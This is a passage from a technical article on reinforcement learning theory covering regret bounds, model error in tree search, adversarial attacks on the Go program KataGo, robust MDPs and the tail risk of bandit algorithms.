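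For episodes with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and the same transitions at every step, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$. Papers use several conventions, and the same result can look quite different under each of them:

| Setting | Reward scale | Lower bound on worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, same transitions at every step | At most 1 per episode | $\sqrt{SAK}$ |
| Episodes, same transitions at every step | At most 1 per step | $\sqrt{HSAT} = H\sqrt{SAK}$ |
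| Episodes, transitions may differ between steps | At most 1 per step | $H\sqrt{SAT} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$ |
| One unbroken run with diameter $D$ | At most 1 per step | $\sqrt{DSAT}$ |

The simpler version of UCBVI has regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which is too high by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in its own setting.

### How Bernstein bonuses save a factor of the horizon

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the next state changing the remaining reward by up to $H$ at every step, which cannot happen throughout an episode. For example, if an early transition decides whether the agent earns 10 or 0 in total, with equal probability, the variance of the next state's value is 25 at that step and zero afterwards, because the outcome is settled.

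The law of total variance makes this precise. For a fixed policy and known rewards, the expected sum of the variances of the next state's value over an episode equals the variance of the total reward:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\operatorname{Var}\bigl(V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\bigr)\Bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(\text{total reward}) \le H^2.$$

If each step could have a variance of order $H^2$, the sum would be of order $H^3$.

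Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of an average by its variance instead of its range. The second version of UCBVI therefore uses a bonus of order $\sqrt{L\operatorname{Var}/N} + HL/N$, with the variance estimated from the data, plus a correction in case that estimate is too low. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the main terms over all steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{L\cdot\underbrace{KH^2}_{\text{variances}}\cdot\underbrace{SA\ln T}_{\text{sum of }1/n}},$$

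which is $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithms. The saving is $\sqrt H$ in the regret, and a factor of $H$ in the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss. For large $T$, this matches the lower bound.

The constants are still large. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, found a missing factor of $e$ in the original bounds and reduced the other constants. With three states, three actions, ten steps and $\delta = 0.05$, their Bernstein bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 600 million episodes, and their Hoeffding bound does so until about 60 million. The Bernstein bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 85 billion episodes, because its remainder term is much larger.

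In experiments, the Bernstein version does better much earlier. On random problems with three states and three actions, Drago and colleagues found that it had far lower regret than the Hoeffding version within 100,000 to a million episodes. This is partly due to the variance estimate, but also because the Hoeffding bonus contains $L$ where the inequality requires only $\sqrt L$, and $L$ is above 20 in runs of this length. On RiverSwim, a test in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the main reward, Drago and colleagues' smaller constants reduced regret by a further factor of 1.87.

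### Regret that shrinks with the randomness

The worst-case bound for UCBVI stays at $\sqrt T$ even if the transitions turn out to be deterministic. Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm, MVP-V, whose regret adapts to the amount of randomness without advance knowledge of it. With total reward per episode at most 1 and the same transitions at every step, its regret is at most of order

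$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}^*\,SAK} + MSA,$$

up to logarithms. $\operatorname{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy and starting state, and $M$ is the largest number of possible next states for an action.

For three states, three actions and a million episodes, the first term behaves as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Variance of total reward | Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}^*SAK}$ |
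|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the maximum) | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a deterministic MDP, only the $SA$ term of the bound remains, and that order is optimal. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{\mathcal V SAK}$ for problems with variance $\mathcal V$, so the first term can be improved by at most logarithmic factors.

Their theorem also holds if $\operatorname{Var}^*K$ is replaced by a second measure of randomness, the sum of the variances of the reward and of the next state's optimal value along the path the agent actually takes. Random transitions add to this measure only when they affect how much reward the agent can still collect. For example, in one MDP every action leads to a completely random state, but one action in each state gives a reward of $1/H$ and the others give nothing. The next state is unpredictable, but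 all states are equally valuable, so the second measure is zero.

One visit is not enough evidence for MVP-V to treat a transition as deterministic. After 100 visits with the same outcome, a different outcome could still have a probability of about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. MVP-V's bonus therefore starts very high. In the table's example, with ten steps per episode and $\delta = 0.05$, one part of the bonus exceeds the largest possible total reward until the agent has tried an action more than 240,000 times. Wen and Van Roy's algorithm, which assumes a deterministic system, has at most 90 suboptimal episodes in a problem of this size. The adaptive bound has the right order, but its constants are large enough to outweigh most of the benefit in short runs.

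Zhou and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that saves memory by not storing a model of the transitions. Its regret bound on deterministic problems still grows like $K^{1/4}$, because its estimates include outdated values from early episodes.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, combine variance with the gaps between actions. For a fixed MDP with clear gaps, regret grows only logarithmically with $K$. The main part of their bound is a sum over all worse actions, at every state and step, of terms of order

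$$\frac{\min(H^2,\operatorname{Var}^{c})}{\Delta_h(s,a)}\log K,$$

up to further logarithmic factors. $\operatorname{Var}^{c}$ is a total variance conditional on reaching a given state at a given step, maximised over policies, states and steps. A matching lower bound shows that an average over all episodes would not be enough.

The condition matters because the agent must learn rare states too. If distinguishing two actions takes 500 tries and the agent reaches the state once in 1,000 episodes, learning takes about half a million episodes. The total loss in that state is about the same as in a common state, but spread over many more episodes. An agent that has performed well for 100,000 episodes may still have little idea which action is better there.

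*Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) extends variance-dependent analysis to losses that an adversary can partly corrupt. One lemma bounds the algorithm's total squared loss-prediction error by the sum of a variance term that grows with the number of episodes, the total corruption, and a term of order $SA$.

### What the agent may do while it learns

These bounds limit the total loss over many episodes, not the loss in any one of them. With ten steps per episode, a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes could mean a loss of 0.1 in every episode, or the maximum loss of 10 in 100 episodes and none in the rest. Even the constant bound for deterministic systems allows up to $SAH$ complete failures and does not limit when they occur. Regret also compares expected values, so an episode with zero regret can still end badly by chance.

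Some of the losses come from deliberate exploration. UCBVI gives an untried action the highest possible value, so the agent prefers it to any action it has good reason to think is less than perfect. On a real machine, the agent may try a damaging action because it has no data on that action.

The theory's assumptions limit the harm of such a trial. In UCBVI's setting, a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most $H$, because the next episode starts afresh. UCRL2 assumes a finite diameter $D$, which means the agent can get back from any state. Jaksch and colleagues note that a wrong action can lead into a bad part of the MDP that takes up to $D$ steps to leave, and their regret bound grows in proportion to $D$.

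If the agent can enter a state from which it cannot return, the diameter is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret. Ortner handles this case by comparing the agent with the best policy available in the part of the system where it ends up. A robot that drives off a ledge while exploring could therefore have low regret from that point on, because no policy can get it back up.

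## What if the simulator or the leaf evaluation is wrong?

If the simulator is wrong, a longer search brings the planner closer to the best plan for the simulator, which may be a poor plan in the real world. The convergence theorems for tree search compare the root estimate with $V^*$, the optimal value under the simulator's probabilities. More simulations cannot reveal a difference between the simulator and the world, because they all come from the same simulator. A wrong leaf evaluation does similar harm even if the simulator is exact, although a deeper search can sometimes correct the error.

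### From transition errors to value errors

The *simulation lemma* limits how much a wrong simulator can distort the value of a plan. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities and $\tilde P$ the simulator's. Suppose the L1 distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and the simulator's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy $\pi$, subtracting the simulator's Bellman equation from the true one gives

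$$V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s) = \underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}(P-\tilde P)(s')\,V^\pi(s')}_{\text{wrong probabilities at this step}} + \underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s')\bigl(V^\pi(s')-\tilde V^\pi(s')\bigr)}_{\text{errors from later steps}}.$$

An L1 error of $\varepsilon$ means that the simulator puts at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong states. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the error at this step is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. If $D$ is the largest difference in value at any state, the errors from later steps add at most $\gamma D$. Therefore $D \le \gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

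$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and an L1 error of 0.02, a single step adds an error of at most 0.19, but over many steps the errors can add up to 3.8, out of a highest possible value of 20.

The loss from choosing a plan in the simulator can be twice the error in a single plan's estimated value. The simulator's estimate may be 3.8 too low for the best plan and 3.8 too high for the chosen plan, so the chosen plan may be up to 7.6 worse than the best one in reality.

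Small errors can come close to these limits. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. If the simulator leaves out a breakdown probability of 1 per cent per step, the machine's simulated value is 20 instead of 16.8. Suppose instead that the simulator gives two machines the same breakdown probability of 1 per cent, but the true figures are 2 per cent for A and zero for B. Both have the same simulated value, but A is actually worth 14.5 and B is worth 20, so a planner that happens to pick A loses 5.5.

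A simulator built from data needs many observations to rule out such errors. After $n$ observations of an action with $M$ possible next states, the probability of an L1 error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $(2^M-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, by a sharper form of the inequality of Weissman and colleagues. With three next states, it takes about 24,000 observations to guarantee an error below 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering the bound on the loss from 7.6 to 0.2, which is 1 per cent of the highest possible value, requires an L1 error of about 0.0005 and, by the same inequality, about 35 million observations of every action in every state.

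### Why search finds flattering errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value from many, which favours plans whose values the model overestimates. Suppose one plan is worth 11 and the model's estimate of it is correct. The other plans are each worth 10, but the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With two of these other plans, the planner picks the best plan 71 per cent of the time. With ten it does so 18 per cent of the time, and with 100 almost never. In that last case, the chosen plan has an estimated value of about 12.5 on average but a true value of 10.

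A longer search can lead to a worse decision because it considers more plans and is more likely to find one that the model overrates. Simulating the same plan again averages out sampling noise but does not reduce the model's error. The exploration bonus does not protect against this error either, because it shrinks as simulations accumulate, and an upper-confidence-bound rule directs most simulations to the actions that the model overrates.

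### When a shorter lookahead is better

The same recursion applies to a search of depth $H$ that ends with a leaf evaluation. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest error of the leaf evaluation, measured against the true optimal values in the real world. After a search with unlimited simulations, the error at the root is at most

$$(1-\gamma^H)\,\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2} + \gamma^H\varepsilon_0.$$

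This bound is a weighted average of the simulation lemma's limit and the leaf error. A deeper search gives more weight to the simulator and less to the leaf evaluation, so the bound improves with depth only if the leaf error is the larger of the two.

| Depth | L1 error 0.02, leaf error 10 | L1 error 0.02, leaf error 1 | L1 error 0.002, leaf error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
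| 20 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 45 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

With a good leaf evaluation and a poor simulator, looking 45 steps ahead more than triples the bound. These are worst-case limits, so a deep search will not necessarily do worse in a given problem, but they do show that a designer cannot choose the depth from the leaf error alone.

A planner can also use its search results to improve the leaf evaluation. Shah and colleagues analyse a loop that samples states, estimates their values by tree search, and averages the results of nearby states to form the next leaf evaluation. Each round reduces the largest error. If $d$ numbers describe a state, the loop needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ samples to bring this error below $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many samples for $d = 2$ and about 16,000 times as many for $d = 10$. Any method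 needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ samples, so a better one could lower the exponent $d+4$ by at most 2.

This result assumes that similar states have similar values and that the loop samples states uniformly from the whole state space. Neither assumption holds for programs that learn by playing against themselves. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so similar positions can have very different values, and self-play produces only the positions that the program's own style of play leads to.

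### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A Go program's simulator is exact because the rules are simple to program, but the neural network that evaluates the leaves can be wrong. The network is accurate enough on average for superhuman play. However, $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error over all positions, and an opponent can steer the game towards positions where the error is large.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win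 with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the training data. The original attack soon stopped working, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: KataGo's own training on such positions, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and the defender, and a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. They found new attacks that worked against all three.

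The table shows how often the attacker won. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search for a move.

| Program under attack | Smaller search budget | Larger search budget |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training against the attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
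| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | – | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The figure of 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by FAR.AI, the research institute behind it. Some of the samples are small. The results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, and the 17.5 per cent is 7 wins in 40 games.

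More search consistently made the attacks less successful and nearly eliminated one of them. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. But even 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, did not make the 2022 version safe. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, 64 visits were enough for superhuman play against ordinary opponents, but the strongest attacks still worked at a thousand times as many visits.

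The formula for leaf error helps explain this. Go has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the term $\gamma^H\varepsilon_0$ does not shrink with depth. A deeper search helps only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as those after the ring has been captured. KataGo also uses the network to guide which moves it searches, so extra visits may not go to the line of play that would expose the mistake.

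The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the weakness does not come from convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions.

### Transition probabilities that change over time

A simulator that is exact today can become wrong if the system changes. Cömer and colleagues leave this case out of their theorem, although they point out that real systems often change, especially when people are involved.

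If the transition probabilities change on a known schedule, the designer can include the time in the state and let the simulator use the right probabilities for each step. Each chance node then still has fixed probabilities, so the theorem applies. If the simulator changes during the search, for instance because it is still learning, the draws at a chance node no longer come from a single distribution, and the theorem does not apply.

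If the transition probabilities change in unknown ways, the simulator's error can grow with time. Suppose the simulator is exact at the moment of planning and the true probabilities then drift by an L1 distance of up to 0.001 per step, so that the error after $t$ steps is at most $0.001t$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the recursion gives a value error of up to 3.6. This is almost as much as a constant error of 0.02 allows, because the discounted rewards come on average from about 20 steps ahead, when the drift can have reached about 0.02. Frequent replanning with an updated simulator limits the drift, but each new plan still covers future steps over which the probabilities change.

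### Planning for the worst model in a set

A *robust MDP* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution that the designer considers plausible. The planner looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst distributions in the set. For known rewards, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q_{\text{rob}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{\text{rob}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{rob}}(s) = \max_a Q_{\text{rob}}(s,a).$$

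Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the simulator's. Take the earlier action R, which leads to a state worth 0.9 with probability 0.8 and to one worth 0.1 with probability 0.2. Its ordinary value is 0.74. If up to 0.1 of the probability may move from the good state to the bad one, its robust value is 0.66. A robust planner would therefore prefer a safe action worth 0.7. (It still averages over chance outcomes within the worst model, so this is not the same as an aversion to risk.)

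The equation takes the worst case separately at every state, action and step, so the robust value also holds when the true probabilities change over time, provided they never leave the set. The disadvantage is that the planner can be too cautious. If a boat's designer does not know whether the wind is mostly from the north or the south, the robust planner assumes the least convenient wind at each point of the route, even though no real wind behaves that way.

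Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, brought this idea into tree search with an algorithm called Robust-Power-UCT. It keeps the polynomial exploration bonus and the power mean from the 2024 work on random transitions. At each chance node, it places an ambiguity set around the observed frequencies and uses the worst average in that set instead of the ordinary one. The theory allows the same treatment for rewards. The three sets in the experiments measure distance differently:

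- **Total variation** is half the L1 distance. It limits how much probability can move, regardless of where it goes.
- **Chi-squared** distance divides each squared change by the original probability, so changes to rare outcomes count for more.
- **Wasserstein** distance takes into account how far apart the states are, so moving probability to a neighbouring state costs less than moving it to a remote one.

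Computing the worst average over $S$ possible next states takes little more time than computing an ordinary one, on the order of $S\log S$ operations instead of $S$.

The theorem shows that the expected root estimate converges to the robust value at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for ordinary planning. The proof needs a new version of the transition lemma. Errors of at most $x$ in the value estimates of the next states change the worst average by at most $x$. If the observed frequencies are close to the simulator's probabilities, the worst average around the frequencies is close to the one around the probabilities. The two errors together have a polynomial tail, so the induction from the leaves to the root works as before. One inequality in the printed proof has $n^3$ in an exponent where Hoeffding's inequality gives $n$, but correcting this changes only the constant.

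Dam, Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show how the constants depend on the depth or the number of actions and states. Rare outcomes are one reason to expect large constants. The experiments use a total-variation budget of 0.5, which allows an outcome with probability 0.01 to have a weight of 0.51 in the worst case. The search still draws that outcome only about once in a hundred tries, so the estimate may depend mostly on a state that the planner has hardly examined.

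The robust guarantee also relies on several assumptions about the model:

- The true probabilities must lie in the ambiguity set at every state and action. The designer chooses $\rho$, and the theorem gives no way to check that it is large enough.
- The simulator must be able to produce every outcome that matters. The tree has no value estimate for a state that the simulator never returns.
- The leaf evaluation must be sound. In Robust-Power-UCT, it comes from playouts with a simple policy, and these run in the ordinary simulator without any protection against model error.

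### The experiments with Robust-Power-UCT

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues tested the algorithm on FrozenLake by planning with one slip probability and playing with another. Each search used 4,000 simulations, and each result comes from 100 runs. The table shows the percentage of successful runs when the true slip probability was 0.3.

| Slip probability in the simulator | Ordinary planner | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
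|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 71 | 71 | 62 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 42 | 65 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 25 | 48 | 45 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |

With slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 in the simulator, the chi-squared and Wasserstein versions did much better than the ordinary planner. But every planner did worse with the correct simulator than with one that left out slipping, probably because 4,000 simulations are far too few once slips make the tree branch. In the 2024 tests on FrozenLake, scores were still rising at well over 100,000 simulations per move. The results therefore mix model error with search error. The robust versions also led when the simulator was correct, and protection against a wrong model cannot explain that advantage.

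The four planners scored similarly when the simulator had no slipping. That fits the assumption about outcomes, because such a simulator returns one next state per action, so the tree contains no worse outcome for a robust planner to account for.

In the Gambler's Problem, the player starts with 5 units, bets any amount at each step, and wins on reaching 10. The paper reports that the ordinary planner bet everything at once when the simulator's winning probability was 0.5 or more, and failed badly when the true probability was lower. It credits the robust planners' better results to smaller bets. This explanation does not fit the rules. If each bet wins with probability 0.4, betting everything at once succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and no strategy can do better. Betting one unit at a time succeeds only 12 per cent of the time.

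A third test, on when to exercise a financial option, is easier to interpret. The ordinary planner's reward fell from about 5 to nearly 0 when the probability of a price rise was 0.8 instead of the 0.5 in its simulator, while the robust planners' rewards stayed steady. Together the tests show that planning for a worst case can make results less sensitive to the simulator's settings, but not how much of the benefit comes from robustness to model error.

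### Search inside learned models

Many recent planners search inside a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict the consequences of actions. Most of the evidence on model errors comes from robot control with the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones near them, and repeats. Although it does not use upper confidence bounds, CEM exploits model errors in the same way as planners that do, because both pick the plans with the best predictions.

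*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tracks this effect during the search. It runs CEM for 30 rounds with 300 action sequences each. After every round, it executes the current plan in the true simulator and compares the plan's predicted cost with its actual cost. In some problems, an early round finds a plan that works, and a later round replaces it with one that has a lower predicted cost but fails. None of the scores in the study reliably separated the failing plans from the successful ones. The effect also occurred with a second search method and on all three world models in the study.

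But more search can also help. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates failures in which the planner never samples a good plan from those in which the model ranks a bad plan above it. It tells them apart by having the model score a known solution. On the robot benchmark Metaworld, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than the plans CEM had found, so the model's scoring was at fault. Two models trained on real robot data failed in the same way in a simulated kitchen. In other environments the search was at fault, and a larger search reduced the actual cost only in those environments.

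In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned predictor with the true dynamics barely improved the planner, and on one task it made the results worse. A perfect simulator does not help much if the search fails to find the right plan, as the FrozenLake results also suggest.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction measurable by defining model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the model's predictions and a given computing budget. The rest of the failure rate is search error. Nobody can test every planner, but finding one that fails less often puts a bound on both errors. If the original planner fails in 30 per cent of cases and another planner with the same model and budget fails in 20 per cent, then model error is at most 20 per cent and search error accounts for at least 10 percentage points of the original failure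 rate.

Language models can also act as simulators. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), LLM-MCTS introduced this approach in 2023, using a language model to predict the next state and Monte Carlo tree search to choose what to explore. RAP, from the same year, used one model both to propose actions and to predict their results. On a block-stacking task, this allowed a 33-billion-parameter model to outperform GPT-4, which reasoned without search.

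Planning with a poor simulator can also be worse than not planning. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated work sprint. Looking three steps ahead scored 7.5, both with the true dynamics and with code that reproduced them. A simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0. The program assumed that nothing had changed whenever it could not read the model's reply, so some of the failures may come from badly formatted replies rather than wrong predictions. The result is evidence only about that system in one small environment.

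If a language model's predictions come from a fixed distribution for each state and action, with finitely many next states, they define their own MDP. A suitable tree search then converges to the best plan for that MDP. But without a bound on the L1 error of the predictions, the simulation lemma can't bound how well the plan performs in the real world. *GATS* (2026), a tree-search planner, assigns every language-model prediction a confidence of 0.5, regardless of its accuracy. It also stores each prediction for reuse, so a wrong prediction affects every later simulation that needs it.

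High average accuracy would not be enough to supply the bound. Suppose a model of a deterministic world predicts the next state correctly for 99 per cent of state-action pairs and wrongly for the rest. The L1 error on the wrong pairs is 2, the maximum. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lemma then allows a value error of up to 380, although no value can exceed 20. If some of those errors make an action look better than it is, the search will tend to choose that action.

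However, many prediction errors are harmless. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of a learned model's plans is only weakly related to its total prediction error, but strongly related to its errors in the variables that matter for the decision. This is consistent with the derivation of the simulation lemma, in which a wrong next state affects the result only if its value differs from that of the right one. For example, a robot's model can get the colour of a wall wrong without changing the plan. A model with a large L1 error may therefore produce good plans, but to prove that its errors are harmless, a designer would have to know the true values of the predicted and correct states.

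## Does a guarantee about the average limit the bad cases?

A guarantee about the average limits some bad cases loosely and others not at all. Unlucky early simulations can mislead a search into recommending a poor action. A bound on expected regret makes this rare, although rules tuned for the lowest expected regret let it happen far more often than necessary. A search can also work perfectly and recommend an action that is best on average but occasionally ends in disaster. No bound on regret limits this, because the action has zero regret. A planner with a different objective can avoid such actions, but only if its simulator produces the disasters often enough for the search to detect them.

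### How often a well-tuned rule goes badly wrong

An average puts only a weak limit on the bad cases. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ is at most the expected regret divided by $x$. If a rule has an expected regret of 46 after 10,000 pulls, its regret exceeds 500 with probability at most about 9 per cent. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn study optimised rules, which reach Lai and Robbins's lower limit on expected regret. They show that for many reward distributions, the true probability falls no faster as $x$ grows than Markov's inequality requires, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of $x$. With normally distributed rewards, the probability of a regret above $x$ is roughly $1/x$ (a tail exponent of $-1$), up to values of $x$ proportional to the number of pulls $n$.

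The exponent comes from a trade-off between two rates. Let the best arm have mean $\mu_1$ and the next best $\mu_2$, and suppose that the best arm's early rewards look like draws from an arm with a lower mean $m$. An optimised rule then pulls it only about $\ln n/d(m,\mu_2)$ times. Here $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples from one distribution reveal that they do not come from another. The real arm produces such misleading rewards with a probability of about $e^{-d(m,\mu_1)}$ per pull, so the whole accident has probability of about

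$$n^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}.$$

For normal rewards, $d$ is proportional to the squared distance between the means. With a gap of 0.1, the exponent is $-4$ if the best arm's early average lies 0.1 below the second arm's mean, $-1.21$ if it lies 1 below, and $-1.02$ if it lies 10 below. The most likely route to a huge regret is therefore a few very low rewards from the best arm, after which the rule rarely tries it again. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret the worse arms' averages are close to their true means, so the regret comes from underestimating the best arm, not from overestimating the others.

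Rewards that are only wins or losses give a thinner tail because no single result can be worse than a loss. For the arms with means 0.55 and 0.45, the exponent is $-\ln 0.45/\ln 0.55 \approx -1.34$. In a run of 10,000 pulls, KL-UCB, an optimised relative of UCB1, abandons the better arm after about 15 straight losses, which happens in about one in 220,000 runs. With UCB1's wide bonus, the corresponding losing streak is far rarer, with a probability of about $10^{-32}$, though the bonus looks wasteful if expected regret is the only measure.

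### Slightly wrong assumptions about noise

An optimised rule for normal rewards needs their variance as an input. If the designer assumes $\sigma^2$ and the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$, the tail exponent becomes $-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10 per cent changes the exponent from $-1$ to $-0.81$, and expected regret then grows at least about as fast as $n^{0.19}$ instead of $\ln n$. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, expected regret grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt n$.

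Correlation between rewards also weakens the guarantee, even when the assumed variance is correct. If each reward of an arm has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the exponent is no better than $-1/3$ and expected regret grows at least roughly like $n^{2/3}$. Payoffs at the inner nodes of a search tree also depend on earlier payoffs. Their dependence has a different form, so these figures do not carry over to UCT, but they show that modest dependence can undo a logarithmic guarantee.

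Fan and Glynn suggest exploring more by multiplying the exploration term by a constant $k$. This makes the exponent $-k$ or lower. It also multiplies expected regret by $k$, but keeps it logarithmic if the true variance is up to $k$ times the assumed one. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of losing the best of two normal arms over 10,000 pulls from the order of one in 10,000 to the order of one in 100 million. In simulations of 7,000 pulls with $k$ set to 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, the measured exponents approached $-k$.

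### A thinner tail and its price

A larger constant still leaves a polynomial tail. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that this is unavoidable for any rule whose expected regret is logarithmic on every fixed problem. Allowing slightly more regret does not help enough. If expected regret on every fixed problem still grows more slowly than every power of $n$, the worst-case probability of a regret proportional to $n$ cannot fall as fast as $e^{-n^b}$ for any positive $b$. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore let regret on fixed problems grow faster and use the bonus

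$$\frac{A}{s}, \qquad A = \sigma\sqrt{\eta\, n\ln n},$$

where $s$ is the number of pulls of the arm, $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\eta$ is a tuning constant. The usual bonus divides by $\sqrt s$.

To see why this helps, suppose the best arm's index falls to $\Delta/2$ below its true mean after $s$ pulls. The noise in those pulls must then add up to $-(A + s\Delta/2)$ or less. For noise with tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, the probability is at most

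$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(A+s\Delta/2)^2}{2s\sigma^2}\Bigr) \le \exp\Bigl(-\frac{A\Delta}{\sigma^2}\Bigr),$$

since $(a+b)^2 \ge 4ab$. The right-hand side does not depend on $s$. A few pulls would have to be wrong by an enormous amount, and many pulls would all have to err in the same direction. Adding up over all values of $s$ costs a factor of at most $n$, so the probability of a regret proportional to $n$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for some positive $c$. No rule with a worst-case expected regret near $\sqrt n$ can improve on the power of $n$ in that exponent.

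The worst-case expected regret over all problems stays of order $\sqrt{n\ln n}$, as it is for ordinary upper-confidence-bound rules, but regret on easy problems is higher. For the arms with means 0.55 and 0.45, with $\eta = 4$ and ignoring the noise in the averages, the two indices balance when the worse arm has had about 2,190 of 10,000 pulls. That is a regret of 219, while Lai and Robbins's limit is 46. After a million pulls, the regret is about 3,600 and the limit about 69.

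In a short run, reducing the risk of very bad outcomes need not lower the average reward. Simchi-Levi and colleagues simulated two arms with means 0.8 and 0.2 for 500 pulls, 5,000 times. The best of four exploration settings gave a mean total reward of 390 with the ordinary bonus and 393 with the new one. A visible share of runs with the ordinary bonus, especially at low exploration settings, ended near 100, the expected total from always pulling the worse arm, but almost no runs with the new bonus did. The exploration setting still matters with the new bonus. In a simulation with four arms, its mean total reward fell from 371 to 310 as exploration increased.

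This bonus uses the total number of pulls $n$, which is not known at an inner node of a search tree. Replacing $n$ with the current count $t$ preserves the guarantee for a single bandit and makes the bonus proportional to $\sqrt{t\ln t}/s$. AlphaGo Zero's bonus has the same form, apart from the logarithm. Simchi-Levi and colleagues later studied the whole regret distribution and found that knowing $n$ still helps on a fixed problem. If expected regret is allowed to grow like $\sqrt n$, the smallest achievable probability of a regret above $x$ falls from roughly $e^{-\sqrt x}$ when $n$ is unknown to roughly $e^{-\sqrt n}$ when it is known. None of these results covers the drifting payoffs in a search tree.

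A planner can also guard against an unlucky search by repeating it with fresh random numbers and comparing the recommendations. If one search errs once in 220,000 times, two independent searches both err about once in 48 billion. Repetition does not help if the action that scores best on the objective can still lead to disaster, because even a correct search will recommend that action.

### When the best average includes ruin

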